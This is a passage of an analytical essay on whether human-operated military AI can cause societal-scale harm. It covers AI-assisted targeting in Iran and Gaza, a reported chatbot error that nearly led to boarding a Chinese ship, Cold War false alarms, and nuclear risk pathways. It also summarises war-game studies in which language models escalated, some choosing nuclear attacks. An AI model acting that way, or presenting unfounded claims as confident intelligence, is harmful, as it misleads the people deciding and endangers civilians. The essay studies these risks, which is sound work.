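The UN mission was harsher, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and at a sports centre in Lamerd, where the mission said 22 civilians had died. Central Command denies striking Lamerd. The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", meaning that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, not that anyone meant to kill children. But the mission thought the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence, because American forces had acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*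 reports.

Reuters first reported that the Americans had relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site. It later withdrew this claim and referred to the site's closeness to a naval complex, according to its corrected story, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding is not binding. The mission interviewed 73 people for its report, but the US government did not answer its requests. A White House spokeswoman said in response that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, though, they support the mission on the most important question, whether commanders knew of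 the risk.

### Why 86 seconds is the wrong number

Planners drew up the list of the first day's 1,000 targets beforehand, in what The New Indian Express calls "a matter of days". They did not have a single person review it in 24 hours, which would have allowed about 86 seconds per target. As a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers working five eight-hour days could have spent 48 minutes on each target. Many of the sites had also been in the database for years, and analysts had looked at the Minab building repeatedly.

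A better measure is how long it takes to update a record. Starting in 2017, American intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand old targets in North Korea, which required new satellite images and other intelligence. At that rate, about ten a day, updating 1,000 targets would take more than three months, and the planners of the Iran war had only days. Time was therefore short for updating records, before anyone was asked to approve a strike. A reviewer who spent 48 minutes studying an out-of-date record might still have learned nothing from it.

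The 20-second figure from Gaza comes from one officer, but it is better evidence about human review than any average calculated from strike totals, because he was reporting the time he actually spent.

### Old records or new software?

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It has a good case about the origin of the error. People labelled the building and failed to change the label, and the record was wrong long before the Maven Smart System became central to American targeting. Armies also made this kind of mistake before they had such software. In May 1999, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

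Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, also blames people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Shanahan could barely find people to do the work as early as 2017, and that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if it did, the public evidence does not show that Claude or any other model selected the school.

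The case against the software is that it may help explain why nobody caught the error. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It's not clear why, but two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users often understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. Maven may have worked exactly as Palantir designed it, but it was still unreliable in the sense that matters for control, because its users were wrong about what it did. An analyst who thinks the software has already checked a record's age has less reason to check it.

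CNN's report complicates this, because if the targeting platform did display warnings, commanders had the information and chose to go ahead. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called that choice "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. Both reports could be true if the warnings and the misplaced trust involved different people or different parts of the system. CNN's sources also said that the intelligence on many of the targets was more than ten years old, so warnings may have appeared on too many targets to help anyone identify the school.

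On the evidence so far, human-kept records caused the error, and the rush to war is the main reason nobody corrected it. Software probably contributed by speeding up work on the target list and giving some staff false confidence, though how much is unclear. The Pentagon's report could change these conclusions.

Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have suggested an even simpler check that might have flagged the school, which is to compare targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps. In June the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project.

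These changes are sensible, and they show that AI can make targeting safer as well as faster. They also suggest that the Pentagon could have had such a check before the war. But a new warning will help only if commanders act on it, and according to CNN, they overrode existing warnings in February. Human review has also not recovered to the same extent. Central Command refilled a handful of its civilian-harm posts to help with the Iran campaign, but the cuts removed about 90 per cent of the staff who did this work across the Pentagon.

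### Could a longer list kill a million people?

Mistakes like Minab could not plausibly add up to a million deaths. Reaching that number would take about 6,400 such strikes, equal to almost half the 13,000 targets that US forces hit in the first 38 days of the war.

Deliberate policy could come much closer to causing societal-scale harm. Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant Lavender marked. Israel denies having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If the sources are right, the number of deaths the rules would permit depends on the length of the list and the civilian allowance for each target. The table shows the maximum for a short and a long list, counting targets and permitted civilian deaths.

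| Length of list | No civilian deaths allowed | 20 civilian deaths allowed per target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 targets | 50 | 1,050 |
| 37,000 targets | 37,000 | 777,000 |

The last figure is more than a third of Gaza's population. Gaza's Health Ministry had counted about 70,000 deaths from all causes of war by the end of November 2025, less than a tenth of that ceiling, and the sources described the allowance as a maximum for one kind of target in one period. Still, the calculation shows that a permissive rule can allow an enormous number of deaths when the target list is long. A list three times as long, in a larger country and under the same rule, would permit more than two million deaths, even if a person approved every strike and all the bombs were old designs.

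This is a problem for the scale premise, but it only shows what such rules would permit. Software lengthens the list of targets, but an army would still need the bombs, the aircraft and leaders willing to go on for months while the deaths mounted.

### Software and policy in Gaza

The death toll in Gaza is well below the million deaths in the definition of societal-scale harm. Gaza may come closer to meeting the other criterion, the loss of a society's ability to govern itself. If so, siege, ground fighting and occupation explain that better than the use of machine-proposed targets does.

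Nobody has published the figures needed to say how much of the bombing depended on AI. By mid-December 2023 Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, and NPR reported at the time that it was unclear how many had come from the Gospel. Two crude estimates suggest a range. The first uses the Gospel's share in 2021, when it supplied about 13 per cent of the targets Israel struck. The same share of 22,000 would be about 2,900. The second uses the daily rate of strikes, which in late 2023 was more than double that of 2021. If software were responsible for the whole increase, it would account for more than half of the strikes. This second estimate is almost certainly too high, because the government wanted a much heavier campaign after 7 October, whatever tools it had. Neither estimate includes shelling, demolition by ground troops or deaths from hunger and disease.

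Several of the decisions that made the bombing so deadly were clearly policy. *The Guardian* reported that the military began targeting the homes of junior Hamas members, which it had left alone before. Officers said that it usually dropped unguided bombs on these men because guided ones were scarce and expensive. Early in the war, the head of the air force said that "we are not being surgical". Software helped carry out some of these decisions. One program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked suspected militants until they were at home with their families.

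The military also had software that commanders under stricter rules could have used to call off strikes and limit the harm. Each file on a private home included an estimate of how many civilians a strike would probably kill, and an algorithm showed in green, yellow or red how many people were still in a building. Commanders had these estimates and went ahead, which suggests that they had accepted many of the deaths in advance. This makes it hard to blame the outcome on misleading output from a machine.

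The software probably contributed by ending the shortage of targets. Without the software, the air force might have dropped many of the same bombs, but more of them would have fallen on places it had already hit.

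## How a false machine assessment can bring nuclear powers close to war

In Gaza and Iran, the number of strikes limited how many people targeting errors could kill. Deaths from a false report about a nuclear power would have no such limit, because most would result from what each side did afterward. A false report about a single ship could, in principle, contribute to a war that kills millions.

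### From a wrong report to an unwanted war

Inadvertent escalation is the growth of a conflict through acts whose effect on the other side nobody foresaw or intended. The acts themselves can be deliberate. An officer who orders sailors to board a ship means to board it, but does not mean to start a war. With a suspicious ship as the example, the process might go like this:

1. **Someone makes a mistake.** An analyst or a program concludes that a harmless cargo consists of weapons parts.
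2. **The doubt disappears.** The conclusion goes into a formal report, whose readers cannot see how weak the evidence was.
3. **Commanders act.** Given what they believe, this is reasonable, since the ship may reach port if they wait.
4. **The rival's leaders see the action.** They know, or can find out, that the cargo is harmless, so the stated reason looks like a pretext.
5. **They respond.** They might send warships to escort other vessels, or seize a ship in return.
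6. **The response looks like proof.** Officials on the first side wonder why anyone would risk a fight over a harmless cargo, and become surer that it was not harmless.

The timing of a check matters as much as whether one happens. Until the third step is complete, the mistake is easy to correct because commanders can call the aircraft back. After the fourth, they would have to admit the mistake to a rival who may not believe them. Once people have died, even a full admission may not end the crisis.

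### The Chinese ship

US forces completed most of the third step in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated within the military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

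The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst gave a chatbot information from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and similar data) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

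Commanders treated the intelligence like any other report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake, and called off the operation.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. An officer who reads a claim in a chatbot's answer knows where it came from, but the same claim in the standard format looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. Officers are used to trusting that format. The chatbot did not control any ship or aircraft, and people made every decision after it answered.

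The evidence for some of these details is thin. Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency that follows CNN's wording closely, cites four anonymous sources for the plan to intercept the ship. Only two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and only two said planes were in the air.

Only one source said the report "almost started a war", and the same person called the report "entirely false". The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attribute the two remarks to different people, which makes the claim about war look better supported than it is.

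CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That difference may not have affected the error, since a former senior official said the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Accounts conflict on how the chatbot got the classified material. The Indian Express says the analyst fed it in, while Ynetnews and Israel National News describe a system that drew on government holdings. If the second version is right, the tool was probably a government one, since a public chatbot should have no access to secret databases.

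It is also not known what the analyst asked the chatbot. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton study which found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gives those users false confidence. If the analyst already suspected the ship, the chatbot could have repeated that suspicion in more confident language, and automation bias would have made it harder to doubt. But this is a guess, and the chatbot may instead have misread an entry in the manifest. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

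### Would a boarding have meant war?

Probably not, judging by what happened when US forces stopped other ships. They began a naval blockade of Iran on 13 April. By 8 June they had disabled seven ships and redirected 134, according to Xinhua's *U.S. military disables tanker bound for Iran in Gulf of Oman* (2026). That is about two and a half ships a day.

Some of the ships US forces stopped had come from China. In November 2025, before the war, American special operations forces boarded a ship bound for Iran several hundred miles off Sri Lanka. *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (Faucon and Seligman, 2025) reports that the forces seized and destroyed cargo with both civilian and military uses. They later let the ship proceed, according to Ward's *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*. In April 2026, US forces fired on and seized an Iranian-flagged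 ship that Iran's military said had come from China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called this a "forced interception" and urged restraint, according to Kurdistan 24's *China Warns Against Escalation After US Seizes Iranian Cargo Ship in Hormuz*.

Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a more direct challenge. On the high seas, a warship's crew normally needs consent from the country whose flag a ship flies before boarding it. The Chinese government had also called the blockade "dangerous and irresponsible", though Kurdistan 24's *China Condemns US Naval Blockade of Iranian Ports as 'Dangerous and Irresponsible'* describes China as a diplomat in the conflict, not Iran's military partner.

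China and the United States have avoided war after worse incidents than the boarding of a ship, including the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident, which is better supported than the claim that the mistake "almost started a war".

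A small chance of war can still be a serious danger. Suppose that after a boarding, four more things had to go wrong: Chinese forces fire on an American ship, the Americans fire back, the fighting spreads beyond the ships, and it grows into a war that kills 100 million people. If each has a one in five chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all four is about one in 600, and the expected toll is 160,000 deaths. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they could easily be ten times lower.

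Chinese reaction to the news was mild. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese analysts who called for the two countries to work together on AI safety. But the analysts were commenting months later, and the boarding had not happened.

### False missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

Machines produced false warnings about nuclear powers long before chatbots existed. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board.

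The apparent attack came from an exercise program whose simulated data had got into the live warning system. Officers directly contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

NORAD then built a separate facility for testing, but a different fault caused a false alarm on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. A 46-cent computer chip had failed. The warning system constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was changing some of the zeros to twos.

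Officers grew suspicious because the screens in different headquarters showed different numbers. The radar and satellite stations had again detected nothing. The same fault caused another alarm three days later, and bomber crews started their engines again before officers dismissed it. Engineers later added a check to detect corrupted messages.

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

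By his own account, Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false, although Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says that he decided not to alert them. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, did not trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. He later admitted that he had not been sure. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the officers and politicians above him might also have rejected the warning, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

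### The KGB's search for a surprise attack

The Soviet programme RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, went wrong more gradually. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began it in 1981 because its leaders feared that the United States was planning a surprise attack. They told officers abroad to look for signs of preparation, such as lights on at night in government buildings or blood drives.

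A computer model in Moscow compared Soviet and American power, according to a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered 60 percent adequate for Soviet security and anything below 40 percent dangerous. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

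The model turned a vague fear into a number that was approaching a danger threshold. But its designers had chosen the factors and weights, so its accuracy depended on their assumptions. A score of 45 did not measure whether an American president meant to attack.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described a similar problem with reports from abroad. He and his colleagues did not believe that an attack was coming, but they reported signs of one because Moscow had asked for them. Officials there then took the reports as confirmation.

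No single check stopped RYAN. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response, which avoided giving Soviet officers another apparent sign of an attack. The advisory board considered his decision fortunate but poorly informed, because he did not know how worried Soviet leaders might be. Gordievsky's warnings also helped persuade British and American leaders that the Soviet fear was real.

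Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Simon Miles, who has studied records from several Warsaw Pact countries, argues that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during Able Archer and that RYAN was still being built. RYAN is therefore weak evidence that the world came close to war in 1983, but better evidence of how people can build their fears into a warning system and then mistake its output for independent support for those fears.

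### Ten times as many reports

The Cold War warning systems were built to detect a few kinds of event, whereas a chatbot can help an analyst write a report about almost anything, and much faster than before. As with Maven's targets, producing more reports can lead to more mistakes in total, even if accuracy improves.

Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports a month and 2 per cent contain a serious error, which makes 20 bad reports. With AI, they write 10,000 reports a month and the error rate halves to 1 per cent. They now produce 100 bad reports a month, five times as many. To keep the number at 20, the error rate would have to fall to 0.2 per cent.

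Checking also becomes harder. If reviewers used to catch 90 per cent of the errors, two bad reports a month got past them. If the same reviewers now have a tenth of the time for each report and catch only half of the errors, 50 bad reports a month get past them, 25 times as many as before.

The calculation may exaggerate the danger, because most reports do not lead to any use of force. The extra 9,000 reports could be about routine matters, and some might contradict a false report and help someone catch it. The danger depends on how many false reports reach a commander who can send aircraft, and there is no public count of these.

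The volume may be large. TechRadar cites a Pentagon statement that more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. Most of those prompts probably had nothing to do with intelligence. But if one in a million led to a false report on a serious matter, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had already occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. According to Ynetnews, veteran officials also told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to publish quickly.

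### When three reports are worth one

Commanders often guard against a bad report by waiting for a second one to confirm it. This fails if both reports rest on the same mistake, as all the reviews of the Minab school did.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one suspicious ship in 100 is carrying weapons parts. An analyst's reports correctly flag 90 per cent of those ships but also flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 suspicious ships, there would be 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so a flagged ship would have only about a 15 per cent chance of carrying weapons parts.

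If three analysts working independently all raise the alarm, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. But if all three put the same question to the same model and pass on its answer, the chance is still about 15 per cent. A commander who thought their reports were independent would therefore put the chance at about 98 per cent when it was really about 15.

In June 1980 officers became suspicious partly because their screens disagreed. Analysts who rely on one model may lose that kind of clue, though the problem may be less severe in practice because a model can give different answers to different wordings of a question. US officials also complained to CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent rules. This makes it harder to enforce a standard for checking, but it may make it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake. The protection is weaker if different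 companies' models often make the same errors, and nobody has published a test of that on intelligence work.

### Good checking or good luck

A defender of the control premise can point out that officials checked the report on the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it, so the episode only wasted some fuel and caused some embarrassment. Critics can answer that the officials checked just in time by luck.

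Which of these is right depends on why they checked the intelligence. If a rule required them to confirm it before any armed boarding, the same check should catch the next false report. If they checked only because one officer had a doubt that others might not have had, the next false report may go unnoticed. The Indian Express says that "more experienced analysts" caught the error, which would fit a regular review, but the other accounts do not mention these analysts. Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain how the error was discovered.

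The known timing suggests a weak system of checks, because the report had circulated widely and planes had taken off before anyone discovered that it came from a chatbot. Officials told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. Still, an armed boarding is unusual enough that a commander might ask for a final check even without a rule about AI.

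The evidence for human checks at NORAD is much stronger. A Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart in October 1980 concluded that the people in the system had done their job, and that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. Goldwater and Hart counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as a possible attack, and the officers rejected them all. If the alarms had been equally hard to judge, this record would make a failure rate above about 2 per cent unlikely. But most were probably much easier to reject than the famous ones, so the failure rate for convincing false alarms could be higher.

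No comparable record exists for intelligence reports written with AI, and counting the famous near misses would be a poor substitute. Reviewers who missed 45 per cent of errors would still have a one in 20 chance of catching five in a row. The near misses are also a biased sample. They exclude errors that nobody caught, as in Minab, and errors that someone catches at once rarely reach the newspapers.

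NORAD's officers could ask a radar crew whether there were missiles in the sky and get an answer within minutes. A chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo is harder to check. Someone who doubts it has to go back to the manifest and the intercepted messages, find out which of them the chatbot used, and perhaps ask an expert what the material is for. If the documents are ambiguous, the only conclusive check may be to open the containers.

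### A Chinese ship in 1993

Bad intelligence caused a very similar crisis before AI. In July 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, then searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. The US government refused to apologise.

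Analysts made this mistake without a chatbot, so it is fair to ask what AI adds. Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, agrees that the problem is older than AI. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. Such officers did not explain how uncertain their information was, or even ask where it came from. But Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

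Her explanation is plausible and fits the ship case, but it is based on experience, not on data comparing how often analysts go wrong with and without AI. AI could also catch human mistakes, for instance by comparing a report with the documents it cites. The best reason to expect more false alarms is that a chatbot lets an analyst who is careless with sources write many more reports in a week.

The United States also responded more cautiously in 1993 than it was preparing to in 2026. The *Yinhe* was stuck at sea for weeks, and Chinese officials were furious, but the delay gave diplomats time to arrange a search that both governments accepted. If US commanders in 2026 had followed the ship while someone reread the manifest, a mistake would have been much less dangerous.

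## AI advice in nuclear decisions

Diplomats had weeks to settle the *Yinhe* dispute, but a president warned of incoming missiles has about half an hour if they come from another continent, and less if from a submarine near the coast.

Nuclear weapons are relevant to whether human-operated military AI can create societal-scale risk because they already exist and people control them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep the decision to use these weapons. The United States and China said so jointly in 2024. It is still an open question whether AI that only informs the decision, or changes the conditions under which it is made, can make a nuclear war more likely.

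### How many people a nuclear war could kill

A single nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people today, so a few on large cities would pass the threshold of a million deaths. Maas and colleagues report estimates that the American war plan of 1955 would have killed about 60 million people in the Soviet Union, and that the 1962 plan, which used the whole arsenal, would have killed about 285 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths, which included people killed by fallout in neutral countries and countries allied with the United States.

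Those figures leave out famine. Burning cities would send up soot, and any soot that reached the stratosphere would block sunlight and cool the ground for years. Maas and colleagues cite research on a war with 100 bombs, in which American and Chinese harvests of maize and wheat fall by about 20 to 40 per cent over the first five years, putting as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, their smallest scenario, would kill about 27 million people directly and another 255 million through starvation. In their largest scenario, a war between the United States and Russia, about 360 million people die directly and more than five billion starve.

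Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food, and its results depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional war and found that little of the soot would rise that high, so the climate would hardly change. Climate scientists who disputed this replied that the simulated city contained too little flammable material. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has observed a hundred cities burning at once.

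Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill range from tens of millions to billions. Even 27 million deaths would far exceed the threshold of one million for societal-scale risk. If AI can make such a war materially more likely while people stay in command, then the premise that human-operated military AI cannot create risk on this scale is false.

### Six ways AI could raise the risk

Maas and colleagues describe six hypothetical ways this could happen:

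1. A state could build AI into nuclear command itself. Software might authorise a launch, or it might choose the targets after people had ordered one. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went some way towards this. Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the arsenal semi-automatically if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few officers remained part of it.
2. AI could speed up a war so much that leaders have to decide in a hurry. They may feel this pressure just because they believe the enemy's AI is fast.
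3. AI could fail in systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as electricity grids, intelligence computers or the vehicles that carry warheads.
4. AI-made disinformation could mislead leaders during a crisis. A third party might spread it to start a war between two others.
5. AI could help hackers break into nuclear command systems. Some of these systems also serve conventional forces, so an intrusion aimed at conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear attack.
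6. AI could help a state find the weapons that its enemy relies on for retaliation.

Only an automatic launch would take the decision away from people, and Maas and colleagues found few states interested in one. In every other case, a person could still give the order, but with less time, worse information or more reason to be afraid. A state that banned AI from its own nuclear forces would still be exposed to disinformation and hacking from outside.

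Such a ban would be hard to define anyway. The US military is building a network called JADC2 to connect its sensors and commanders, with AI to organise and analyse the incoming data. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into the network, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Software built for conventional war could therefore affect what nuclear commanders see, even if no chatbot advises the president.

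Maas and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the six is. The sixth could make a deliberate nuclear attack look reasonable to a leader who does not want a war.

### Finding the weapons that are meant to survive

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate. If a surprise attack could destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons, they would not deter an enemy who was willing to strike first. Nuclear powers therefore try to keep some weapons, called second-strike forces, where an enemy cannot find them, usually on submarines or on trucks that move around the countryside.

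Submarines are hard to find because they are quiet and the sea is noisy. AI could pick out faint patterns in data from many sensors. Maas and colleagues think that better and cheaper naval drones could track nuclear-armed submarines.

To destroy a country's nuclear-armed submarines at sea, an attacker would have to find all of them at about the same time. If four are at sea and the attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all four is 1 in 10,000. If new sensors and software raise the chance for each submarine to 80 per cent, the chance of locating all four rises to 41 per cent. Britain is more vulnerable because its nuclear weapons are all on submarines and it normally has only one submarine on patrol.

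Mobile missiles are easier to see but difficult to hit before they move. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour. An analyst takes an hour to notice the launcher, and a missile then takes 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If software notices the launcher immediately, the radius shrinks to 20 kilometres and the area to about 1,260 square kilometres, which is a ninth of the size but still far too big for one warhead to cover. The attacker would also have to keep the launcher in view until the missile landed, using drones or a succession of satellites.

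Better tracking lowers the amount of fear it takes to make a first strike look sensible. Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 million citizens if the enemy strikes first. If the enemy's weapons are well hidden, striking first would still cost 90 million lives in retaliation. A leader who counts only those lives would strike only if more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. Now suppose that better tracking would let a first strike destroy most of the enemy's weapons and cut the loss to 20 million. Being just over 20 per cent sure would then be enough. (A leader who also cared about the enemy's dead, or who doubted the estimate, would need to be surer.)

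A country whose weapons have become easier to find also has reasons to act early. In a crisis it might scatter its launchers, give officers in the field authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as its radars indicate incoming missiles. These steps make retaliation more certain but mistakes more dangerous. With launch on warning, officers would have only minutes to recognise a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov faced. The enemy may also take launchers leaving their bases as a sign of attack.

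Maas and colleagues point out that drones stationed near nuclear forces just to monitor them could convince the other side that the drones are scouting targets for a first strike, even if the tracking does not work.

Attempts to hunt mobile missiles have a poor record. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft spent weeks looking for Iraq's Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's official survey found no firm proof that they had destroyed any. Sensors are far better now, but Maas and colleagues cite an argument that AI will continue to have difficulty recognising mobile launchers because too few reliable images exist to train it on. More capable models alone would not solve this problem, because enemies try hard to keep their hidden launchers from being photographed.

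### Geist's argument that AI helps the side that hides

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, doubts that AI will make nuclear forces easy to find. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that a country could use AI to deceive an enemy by managing decoys, imitating the signals of real missile units and feeding false data to the enemy's sensors. Geist calls a system that does this a "fog-of-war machine". An attacker who faced one could never be confident of having found all of the country's nuclear forces, so deterrence might survive.

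A rough calculation supports this view. If a country with 50 launchers adds 200 convincing decoys, the attacker has to hit 250 objects instead of 50. Even an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of the real launchers would leave five, and five warheads on cities could kill more than a million people. An attacker could respond by building more warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that Russia and the United States are freer to do so since New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals, expired in February 2026.

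Geist's argument is a good answer to the claim that AI will soon make a successful first strike possible, but it is less reassuring about a crisis. Doubt that a first strike would succeed should deter a leader who is thinking of starting a war. But a leader who believes that war is coming anyway may strike if it would save some lives, even if some enemy weapons would survive. Decoys could also cause alarm, because a convincing fake launcher driving out of its base looks just like a real one getting ready to fire.

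### Could AI prevent false alarms?

AI could also make an accidental war less likely. It could compare satellite and radar data within seconds and recognise known causes of false alarms, such as sunlight on clouds or data from an exercise. That would give leaders more time to think. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Even software without AI might have ended the alarm at once by comparing radar tracks with launch notices.

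Reducing false alarms is a good reason to improve warning systems, but the benefit depends on how leaders respond to the alarms that remain. Suppose a warning system produces ten convincing false alarms a year, and leaders would act on one in 10,000 of them. The chance of a mistaken launch is then about one in 1,000 a year. A better system produces only one such alarm a year, but leaders trust it more and would act on one in 500, which doubles the chance of a mistaken launch to about one in 500 a year. The better system is safer only if leaders would act on fewer than one in 1,000 of its false alarms.

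Engineers also have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they have to train and test the software on simulations. Maas and colleagues warn that adding automatic safeguards can increase the risk of accidents by making a system more complicated and harder to understand.

### The war games of 2024

Researchers outside government can't watch AI advise a leader in a nuclear crisis, so they put language models into war games. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each model went through ten games in each of three starting situations.

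All five models escalated at first. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. When the game began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base. One of GPT-4-Base's stated reasons for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The most alarming result came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that, unlike the models companies offered to the public, lacked the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harm.

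*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with teams simulated by three GPT models in a wargame about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The game had no nuclear options. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

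The results of this study are mixed, although later work has cited it as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. The models were also bad at imitating different kinds of people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

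### What happened in 95 per cent of the King's College games

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, is the best-known study of this kind. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

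The figure of 95 per cent appears in the paper with two different meanings:

| What happened in the game | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
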